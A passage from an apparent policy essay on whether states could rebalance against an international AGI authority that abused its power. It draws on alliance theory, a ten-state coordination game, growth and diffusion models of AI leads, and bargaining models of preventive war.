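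Binding a powerful state through institutions works better early. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied what the winners of major wars do with their power. They can dominate other states, abandon them, or build an order that the others will accept. From 1815 onwards, and most thoroughly after 1945, leading states chose to build institutions that restrained them as well as everyone else. Weaker states accepted these institutions because they limited what a winner could do with a temporary advantage, so a loss would not be permanent. Ikenberry thinks that democracies can promise restraint more convincingly than other governments, and that a large gap in power makes the bargain easier because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear.

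Forethought applies similar reasoning to the founding of an international AGI project. It suggests that a small group of democracies should form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, because they would then bargain from a stronger position and check American power more effectively. They could threaten to close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or start a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the partners would be asking for little and the United States would still control most of what happened.

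Two features of the authority weaken the comparison with 1945. First, a leader has good reason to accept restraints if it expects its advantage to fade, as a winner's advantage usually does after a war. An authority that expected its lead to grow would gain less by accepting them. Second, the authority would itself be the institution meant to bind the strongest member. If its leaders usurped power, members would need another body to bind it, and they would have to create that body after the balance had already turned against them.

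### Bandwagoning for safety and for profit

Theorists disagree about how common bandwagoning is partly because they define it differently. Waltz defines it as joining the stronger side, while Walt defines it more narrowly as aligning with the source of danger. Walt argues that states do this to divert an attack or to share the spoils of victory, but finds that threatened states usually balance instead. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) objected that Walt had tested the theory only on states that already faced a significant threat. States that join the stronger side for gain may not feel threatened, so a study of threatened states will miss many of them.

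Schweller's examples include Italy, which declared war on France in 1940 when France was already losing, and the Soviet Union, which attacked Japan in the last days of the Second World War. Neither acted mainly for security. Other states want to be on the winning side, whichever it is. In the War of the Spanish Succession, Italian states that had seemed loyal to the Bourbons switched to Austria's side after it won a major battle. These cases show that greed and momentum can decide alliances, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

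The objection matters especially for an AI authority, whose benefits would probably arrive long before any threat. Members would have sided with it for profit for years before anyone asked them to resist, so Walt's finding about threatened states may not describe how they would behave at first.

### A game with ten states

A simple game with invented numbers shows why even states that want to resist may not do so. Ten equal states face an authority that has abused its power. Each decides whether to resist or comply without knowing what the others will do. If at least six resist, the authority backs down and all ten regain their independence, which is worth 10 points to each. Those that resisted also gain a say in what replaces the authority, worth another 2 points. If five or fewer resist, the authority stays in control and punishes each state that resisted, which loses 8 points.

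| | Six or more resist | Five or fewer resist |
|---|---|---|
| A state that resists | 12 | −8 |
| A state that complies | 10 | 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which no state could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, all ten states resist, and any state that dropped out would get 10 instead of 12. In the other, no state resists, and any state that resisted alone would get −8 instead of 0. The second outcome is worse for every state, but none can escape it alone. Every outcome in between is unstable because with five or fewer resisters, each resister would do better by giving up, and with six or more, the remaining states would do better by joining.

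The payoffs are the same in both outcomes, so the states' expectations of one another decide which outcome occurs. Suppose a state thinks that each of the other nine will resist with probability p, independently. Let s be the probability that at least five of them resist, which is enough for the attempt to succeed if this state joins. Let t be the probability that at least six resist, which is enough without it. On average, resisting is worth 12s − 8(1 − s), or 20s − 8, while complying is worth 10t.

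If p is 50 per cent, resisting is worth 2.0 and complying about 2.5, so the state complies. At 60 per cent, resisting is worth about 6.7 and complying about 4.8, so it resists. The tipping point is about 52 per cent. A rumour or a well-timed speech could push all ten states across it in either direction.

*Aspiring for change* (2015), a conference paper on middle-class activism, describes the same problem in revolutions. Someone thinking of defying a regime has to estimate how many others will defy it too, because a massive protest may defeat even a repressive regime, while isolated defiance seldom succeeds and can be very dangerous.

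The authority could exploit this problem with threats. If it doubled the punishment to 16, resisting at p = 60 per cent would be worth only about 4.5, less than complying. The authority would not have to carry out the threat, because no state would resist.

The authority could also buy states off. If it reliably removed five of the ten, the remaining five would be one short of the six needed. Removing four would still make a coalition much harder to form, because all six remaining states would have to join, and each would need to be about 83 per cent sure of every one of the others before joining was worth the risk.

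The bribe each state would require depends on what that state believes. If all ten expect to resist, each of the first four knows that the attempt will succeed without it. It gives up only 2 points by staying out, so a bribe slightly larger than that is enough. The fifth knows that its departure would make the attempt fail and lose it 12 points, so the authority would have to offer it more than 12. In total, the authority would give up a little over 20 points to prevent a change that would have given the ten states 120 between them. It could offer even less by hiding its other deals, so that the fifth state did not realise how much its choice mattered. Qin's separate bargains with its neighbours worked in a similar way.

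The problem gets worse if resisters lose something even when they succeed. Suppose they lose 2 points instead of gaining 2, so that they get 8 while states that stayed out get 10. Each state would want six of the others to take the risk. It would no longer be stable for all ten to resist, but any group of exactly six would be stable, and there are 210 such groups. Bolle, an economist at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), notes that games in which a public project needs a minimum level of contributions have many equilibria. The ten states would have to agree on which six should resist, probably without the authority finding out.

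Real states are unequal, which could help or hurt a coalition. A few members with unusual leverage might succeed without five others, but the authority would then concentrate its bribes and threats on those few. The game also assumes that the authority can punish five states as easily as one. This would be doubtful for an army with limited troops but is more plausible for a supplier that can close accounts, although the supplier would lose a customer with each account it closed.

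### Benefits that divide the members

Forethought's terms already offer inducements to non-members in "good standing". These countries would get profits, cheap access to AI, respect for their sovereignty, the right to trade in products developed with the project's AI, and a fair share of resources that become newly valuable. To qualify, a country must verifiably not have tried to train models above the compute limit without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A country that lost its standing would lose all of these benefits, along with AI-related trade.

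Terms meant to discourage theft and racing would also help an authority that had gone wrong. Its leaders could treat a protest as aggression, or investigate a troublesome country for illegal training while leaving its quieter neighbours alone. A two-thirds majority must decide whether a country is in good standing, but leaders who had usurped power might close a country's account before the vote was settled.

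The equity terms could also turn compliant states against the others. Of the 10% of the project reserved for countries in good standing, half would be divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each equal share would be about 0.028% of the project. The plan does not say what would happen to forfeited shares, but one possible reading is that the pool would stay the same size. In that case, if 90 countries lost their standing, the equal shares of the other 90 would double. Countries that went along with an expulsion would then gain from it, which is Schweller's bandwagoning for profit.

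Over time the inducement would become a threat. A government that has just begun to use the authority's AI in its hospitals could return to its old methods if it lost access. After ten years it might have neither the staff nor the records to do so. In the game, losing access is a punishment that starts well below 8 and grows every year without the authority doing anything. Access that runs through the authority's own computers is also much easier to withdraw than a chip or weapon that a member already holds.

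Some evidence suggests that benefits do not secure loyalty. Walt found that superpower economic and military aid had relatively little effect on its own on Middle Eastern alliances during the Cold War. But recipients of that aid could change suppliers. Egypt relied heavily on the Soviet Union until the 1970s and then turned to the United States. If there were only one supplier of frontier AI, a government that wanted to leave would have no alternative, so benefits might do more to keep it from leaving than aid did in Egypt's case, though we cannot infer how much more from the Cold War record.

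### Why fear of exclusion might unite them

States facing an AI authority might also have a stronger reason to resist than the rivals of past leading powers. A country that lost a war in the nineteenth century could usually recover within a generation, but one shut out of superintelligence might never recover. Forethought argues that governments which understood this would know they risked "total disempowerment", and that nobody should assume they would behave as they do today. Paul considers fear of losing independence necessary for hard balancing, and these governments would feel it, so we could infer little about their behavior from the absence of a coalition against the United States after 1991.

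The game gives a rough estimate of how much this fear could matter. If independence is worth 40 points instead of 10 and nothing else changes, a state does better to resist even if it thinks each of the others has only a 40 per cent chance of joining. Resisting is then worth about 5.3 points on average, and complying about 4.0. Greater fear therefore makes states willing to resist on much weaker evidence of support. It is still possible that nobody resists, because a state that acts alone fails however much it values independence.

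Fear of exclusion can also push a state towards obedience, which is its safest course if it thinks the authority will exclude those who disobey. It has reason to resist only if it expects to lose its independence even if it obeys. An authority that picked its victims carefully and treated everyone else well could keep most governments convinced for a long time that obeying was safest. Resistance would become more likely if the authority broke a promise to a state that had complied, since every other compliant state could then expect the same treatment.

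The authority's own rules might help members to act at the same time. Napoleon's opponents had to judge his intentions separately, from his movements and their envoys' reports, whereas members of an authority would share a written charter. If the charter forbade cutting off any member without a two-thirds vote, and a member lost access with no vote, every other government would know that the authority had broken the rule. Each would also know that the others knew, and in the game that knowledge changes a state's estimate of p. The members would already have representatives who met regularly, so they would not need to set up secret contacts before they could talk.

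Members could strengthen this effect by agreeing in advance on how to respond. A pact that obliged all of them to act after a specified breach would give each a reason to expect the others to join, much as NATO's mutual defence clause does. The authority would probably try to stay just short of the breach, for example by slowing a member's access instead of ending it, or by blaming a technical fault. It could also abuse its power lawfully with the support of a majority, and under Forethought's voting rules the United States would have a majority on most questions from the start. Such an abuse would break no rule, so the rules would not make it visible to everyone.

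### How states align around AI now

No such authority exists, so the nearest evidence is how governments behave towards the countries that lead in AI today. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Segal calls the current AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in large clusters of AI chips, and China had about 15 per cent. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to depend less on either leader by gaining an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal doubts that they can succeed if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, because the leaders could then get too far ahead for others to catch up.

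In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, with partners that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and presents it as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. A third group of governments wants to depend on neither. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together on issues including AI. The Finnish–Norwegian appeal of September 2026 also went ahead without the United States or China.

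Signing the Pax Silica declaration can count as balancing or bandwagoning, depending on the definition. Japan bandwagoned by Waltz's definition, because it joined the United States, the stronger AI power. By Walt's definition it balanced, because it fears China far more than it fears the United States. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, which includes China and Russia, and this looks like hedging. It might not count by Lim and Cooper's stricter standard, because a state gives up little by signing a declaration. China is the clearest case of internal balancing, since it is building its own models and chips.

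Hardly any of this is a coalition against the leading power in AI. Most governments want access to American technology, and some also want insurance against losing it. Levy and Thompson found that states behaved in much the same way towards sea powers, which suggests that a new authority would have more trouble choosing among applicants than defending itself against them.

It is less clear how those governments would behave once the authority had power over them. Today they can play suppliers off against each other. Several also depend on American troops for their defence, so their AI choices reflect an older alliance, which they would not have with an international body. A common institution would give them votes and a charter, and they would probably try soft balancing and legal challenges for some time before considering anything stronger. Joining the authority would also require Japan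 or India to stop training frontier models, which Pax Silica does not, so a member that later changed its mind would start from a weaker position than any government now choosing between Washington and Beijing.

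## Whether a lead in AI would keep growing

If an AI authority's lead over its member states kept growing, they would have less time to rebalance against it and less chance of recovering from a failed attempt. Whether the lead would grow depends on how better AI affects AI research and economic growth. The evidence consists of models of these effects, some measurements of today's AI companies, and a lot of guesswork.

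A permanent lead in AI is one that followers could not close even if the leader stopped improving. Such a lead can be small and never grow, while a lead that grows for ten years can still disappear.

Whether a lead is growing can also depend on whether it is measured in years or as a ratio of capability. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level two years late. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is always twice as capable, so the lead is constant by both measures. If the doublings speed up until ten of them fit into two years, the follower is still two years behind, but the leader is about a thousand times as capable. A coalition trying to match the authority would care mostly about the ratio.

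### From better AI to faster AI research

A lead could grow because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, since designing machines is one of those tasks. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, disputed that this was certain, because it is plausible that machine design, like chess, has diminishing returns. A much better designer might then produce only a slightly better machine.

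Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this disagreement into something that researchers could measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips from outside. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

1. how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, which means that they need less compute for the same result;
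2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
3. how much further efficiency that research effort produces.

If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They put the first quantity at about 6.5 and the third at about 1, so the second would have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point.

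The product is then about 0.56. On these figures, a gain of 1 per cent would eventually grow to about 2.3 per cent and then stop. The research loop would enlarge a lead that the authority had for some other reason, such as more chips, but only by a limited amount.

The true figure could be lower or higher. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and human labour is only one input to research, so a given boost to engineers' productivity speeds up research by less. But they also think the return to each extra point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code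 a day as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. A better sign is that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two researchers who worked on the paper discussed factors that might stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

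An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming, but slowly at messier work. An authority with that kind of lead might write much better software than its members long before it could run factories or an army better than they could.

### From output to more machines and labour

The other feedback loop is economic. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce the output needed to build still more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job. Its owner might earn $20 or even $200 an hour from it, and would spend much of the profit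 on more chips.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines how such a loop could affect a country's lead. A country that came to produce nearly everything would have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

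His model uses hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Output at time t is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t),

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country. As an illustration, take two economies that start at 60 and 40 and do not trade with each other, and let k be 0.05/60 per year. The larger one grows at 5 per cent a year to begin with and the smaller at 3.3 per cent.

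| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 1.5 |

Under the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite at the end of year 20, and its share of combined output passes 99 per cent about five weeks earlier. Real output cannot become infinite, so the equation must become inaccurate before then.

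The follower stays exactly ten years behind the leader, reaching 60 in year 10 and 120 in year 20. The gap in output still widens, because each decade of growth adds more than the last.

If the authority's lead in AI grew like this, members would find it steadily harder to assemble a coalition that outweighed it. In the inequality a < e/(e + m), m is the number of ordinary units that each of the authority's units is worth. If m rose from 1.5 to 6 and the coalition wasted none of its strength (e = 1), the authority could match everyone else with about 14 per cent of ordinary resources, down from 40 per cent.

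AI systems arrive in generations. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if each generation takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvements are. This limit would not help a follower much. For example, if each generation adds the square of the current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A follower that is always one generation behind would have half the leader's capability, then a third, a seventh and a forty-third. Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

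### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, and in the model countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining three quarters and outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. Niou and Ordeshook's model uses the same threshold to determine who would win a fight.

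Davidson thinks the United States' lead in AI could raise its share of world output above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would bring the American share to about 70 per cent. (He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current 25 per cent share would exceed 100. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which is 73 per cent of the total.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

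The condition assumes that the other countries trade with one another. If a leader with 45 per cent faces two blocs with 30 and 25 per cent that refuse to trade with each other, it overtakes both combined within ten years under the same equation. An authority below the threshold could therefore outgrow its members if it kept them divided, for instance by making access to its AI depend on whom they traded with.

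The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Semiconductors, for example, depend on essential steps in many countries, and a leader that cut itself off would have to reinvent some of them. Davidson accepts that this would be costly but doubts it would end the leader's advantage. If a sudden break reduced everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead. If output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss.

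This reply works only if the leader can replace what it loses. A country with half of the world's output has farms, mines, power stations and millions of engineers to start from, but an authority that owned little besides data centres would lack these, and its members might be able to stop it before it acquired them.

### Diffusion

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developer to others, and copying is usually easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. DeepSeek built on training methods from American companies, and just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build. Other developers can train their models on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and they can buy chips and robots and take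 them apart.

The leader would also have a strong commercial reason to spread its technology. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. Davidson expects, for instance, that American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, which would then build new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

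It is easy to see in a small model how much depends on the speed of copying. Suppose followers close a fraction d of the gap between themselves and the leader each year (the letter d stood for discovery time in an earlier inequality, which is unrelated). Let D be the amount by which the leader's own growth rate exceeds theirs, and let x be their level as a share of the leader's. Copying raises x by d(1 − x) a year, and the leader's faster growth lowers it by Dx. The two effects cancel out at

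x = d / (d + D).

If D is 0.5, followers settle at 50 per cent of the leader's level when d is 0.5, but at only 9 per cent when d is 0.05. With the lower d, followers that started equal to the leader would be at 62 per cent of its level after one year, 39 per cent after two and 15 per cent after five. These values of d and D are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

In this model, diffusion eventually turns a growing lead into a constant proportional one, which can be small or enormous. This holds only while D stays the same. If the leader's growth keeps accelerating, as in Davidson's model, followers must also copy faster and faster or x will fall again. If D is 5 instead of 0.5, even a d of 0.5 leaves followers at only 9 per cent of the leader's level.

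Copying could also speed up if followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Their AI can study the leader's products for them, and they start with more clues than the inventor had. If human engineers have to do the work, they may need a year to understand a machine that the leader replaced months ago. Leaks may also become rarer once AI does most of the research, because fewer people will know anything worth stealing.

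If the authority held a monopoly and banned outside research, the ban would work mainly by lowering d. Member states might still read about the authority's methods or examine its products, but they could not lawfully use what they learned to train competing models. The ban would also raise D by stopping their own frontier research. The authority could then stay ahead without being very good at keeping secrets.

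Some members would disobey, and past attempts to contain a technology have often failed. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized how Britain's cotton-spinning machines worked, and helped to build the first successful cotton-spinning mill in the United States. Someone who stole the authority's model weights would have a finished model rather than a remembered design, but would still need enough chips to run it.

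### Precedent, and Davidson's conclusion

The last of the four objections is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous example. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the world's output, 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first group.

Davidson gives four reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. Or the group might be a single country whose government could stop any part from breaking away. He finds the last two most persuasive.

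The members of an AI authority would have a problem like that of the 51. Those that helped it exclude a rival would gain, but they would leave fewer states able to object when their own turn came. Ideology would be a weak safeguard in an authority whose members ranged from democracies to dictatorships.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies would be the most likely to try, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian states behind, though a small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. He does not consider an authority with a legal monopoly, but its founding treaty would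 already provide much of the coordination he thinks is difficult.

### An authority with few factories

The authority would start with far less than half of world output, so it would be more like the AI company in Davidson's appendix than like a country. In that scenario, a company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, which gives it nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour. It must then acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor catches up. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion.

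Davidson thought capital might double about once a year just after AGI. At that speed the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that growth might be much faster after an intelligence explosion in software, which made the scenario seem more plausible to him. He still called it unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

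The company is racing against competitors, but a ban on outside research could give the authority nine years instead of nine months. The authority would also be well coordinated internally, so it could avoid trades that helped others catch up. However, members could see it buying land and building factories, and for most of those years it would own much less physical capital than they did. Members would therefore have some time to respond before a growing lead in AI became a lead in everything else.

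### What today's leads show

The leads we can observe now are short. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags in more recent results on particular skills, with about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The tests differ, so these figures do not show that the overall lag has nearly doubled.

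The four-month lag corresponded to 8 ECI points. If each point adds 9 per cent to research productivity, as calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the closed models would make research about twice as productive as the open ones would. Even a four-month lead could therefore be substantial if the leader kept its best models for its own research.

The leading company also changes often. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, Google ranked first in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not have been real. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute, reported that in March the top four companies were within 25 points of one another on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. With a 25-point gap, users comparing two answers would prefer the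 first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

A company can pull ahead and lose its lead within months. Artificial Analysis (2026), which scores models, had Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of every other company in June, but tied with OpenAI at 53 by early September. It changed its tests in between, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had moved ahead in the ways that mattered, but calls the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI "too close to call".

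No company has yet pulled clear of the rest, as we might expect one to do if AI already sped up AI research enough to make leads keep growing. This fits the estimate that the research loop is still too weak. But it is weak evidence about a monopoly, because followers in today's market keep up by means that a monopoly would take away. They hire the leader's staff, read its papers, buy similar chips, query its models and run their own research programmes. In the diffusion model, today's market has a high d and a low D. The companies close behind the leader are also rich and free to train whatever they like, unlike the authority's members.

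The scores also cover only models that companies have released or let others test. An authority without competitors would have less reason to release its best systems, so its members might not know how far behind they were and could mistake a growing lead for a constant one.

A monopoly might, however, make slower progress than today's companies. They spend heavily and release models quickly because they fear losing to one another, and the authority would not face that competition. To predict its lead from today's market, we would need to know how much it slowed its own progress and how much it slowed everyone else's.

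Even a large relative lead would not make followers harmless. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model months behind the best closed models, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A lead on a capability index also does not show whether still greater capability would let an authority overcome states with nuclear weapons.

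### Why a lead might shrink

Extending a lead in AI requires physical inputs that AI cannot produce instantly. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, and a thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Data centres need power, money and permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An authority that relied on its members for sites or chips could reach such limits early, especially if the members chose to withhold them.

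Diminishing returns could also slow the leader before they slow its followers, because the leader would run out of easy discoveries first. Some kinds of improvement are also tightly limited. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. AI that is good only at this kind of optimisation might produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a period of rapid progress that stops once the easy improvements are done.

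The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress possible but unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck.

Technology may eventually reach a point where nobody can improve it further. Davidson gives the example of a United States that reaches this limit after growing to 90 per cent of world output. It then stops growing, and other countries catch up. In the diffusion model, D falls to zero and x rises to 100 per cent for any positive d. Followers that start at 50 per cent of the leader's level and have a d of 0.5 reach 90 per cent in about three years. Those that start at 9 per cent and have a d of 0.05 take about 44 years.

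A lead that is temporary in theory can therefore still outlast the governments subject to it. If the authority's inspectors could hold d at exactly zero, members would never catch up, even if the authority reached a ceiling and stopped improving.

The authority might also become slow because it had no rivals. International projects are often slow. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to produce the first plasma about ten years later. In 2024, its managers expected research operations to start in 2034. Members of an AI authority would argue over contracts, staff and the location of data centres, as ITER's members did. AI could do much of the administrative work, but governments would still have to agree on what they wanted.

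If the authority moved slowly, D would fall, but members would narrow the gap only if they improved faster than it did. A law-abiding member that had given up frontier research would gain nothing from the delay, while states outside the treaty and members secretly breaking it would gain the most. Founders who wanted a monopoly in order to develop AI cautiously would face this problem from the start, because the slower the authority went, the easier it would be for others to overtake it.

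### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The authority could make a lead last by using it to take resources nobody yet controls. Davidson mentions the high seas, patents and above all energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials. A leader that had 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would no longer need better technology to stay ahead, because others would have only a ninth as much energy even if they later learned everything it knew.

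This does not require the leader to take more than its existing share. Davidson is less sure whether the leader could take more, for example by turning 60 per cent of world output into more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries might foresee this and resist. But the first to arrive might have a large advantage, or the leader might persuade the others to let it proceed by convincing them that it would respect their sovereignty.

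Existing law would offer little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but governments disagree about who may own materials extracted from them. Under Forethought's plan for an international AI project, countries in good standing would receive a fair share of newly valuable resources. If the authority owned the only machines that could reach those resources, members would depend on it to deliver their shares.

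The argument about space is more speculative than the others, since it assumes very advanced technology and many years in which nobody stops the leader. The same thing could happen much sooner on Earth, on a smaller scale. An authority might use a few years of superior AI to buy most of the best sites for power plants, or to secure long-term rights to the minerals that robots and chips require. If members waited to catch up until the technology reached a ceiling, the authority might by then have acquired most of the resources they needed to use it.

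## Preventive war and the commitment problem

If the authority's lead were certain to grow, its members' best chance of defeating it would be now. Some might decide to fight while they still could, even if the authority had done nothing wrong. Political scientists call this preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to turn against it. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes its enemy is about to attack.

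Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example of pre-emption, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons yet. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Members of an AI authority would mostly fear what it could do in a few years, so an attack on it would usually be preventive and probably illegal.

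### Why states fight when they could bargain

War is puzzling even for a state that expects to win. Both sides lose something by fighting, so, as Fearon (1995) observed in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. For example, two states might dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of taking all of it and the weaker a 40 per cent chance, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. The stronger state could then expect 50 from a war and the weaker 30, so both would do better with a settlement that gave the stronger anything between 50 and 70. The range is 20 wide because that is their combined loss from fighting.

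Fearon argued that two things can stop rational leaders from reaching such a bargain. One is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their opponents do, and they have a reason to bluff to get better terms, so their opponents cannot simply believe them. The other is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the bargain to war, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can stop it.

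A third possible obstacle is that some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that this is also a commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Better information helps prevent wars caused by bluffing, but it can make a commitment problem more dangerous. In the 1930s Britain and France made concessions to Hitler partly because they were unsure how much he wanted. As Powell points out, Britain went to war after it had become more confident that it could not satisfy him. Members who learned from inspections exactly how fast the authority's AI was improving might lose the doubts that had kept them from fighting.

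### A two-period example

A small example shows how an expected loss of power can lead to war when both sides know all the facts. The members act as a single state, which is declining, and the authority is rising. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The two sides dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The second period counts for 0.9 of the first, so the whole prize is worth 1.9 today.
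- Whoever wins a war takes the prize for all the remaining periods.
- The members would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war in the second period with probability only 0.1. A war costs them 0.1, whenever they fight it.
- Both sides know these numbers and care only about average results.
- The authority makes the offers, and it cannot bind itself now to what it will offer later.

If the members fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23. To prevent this, the authority can offer them at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period it needs to offer only what they could then get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to them, so they attack.

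| Members' chance of winning later | Cost of war to them | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.00 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.36 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Peace |

If the members' later chance of winning is 0.5, they could still get 0.4 by fighting in the second period, so the authority would have to offer them that much. After discounting, this adds 0.36 to the value of peace. If war reduces their payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1, it is not worth starting even now. If the reduction is 0.1, the members attack whenever they expect their later chance of winning to fall below about 36 per cent.

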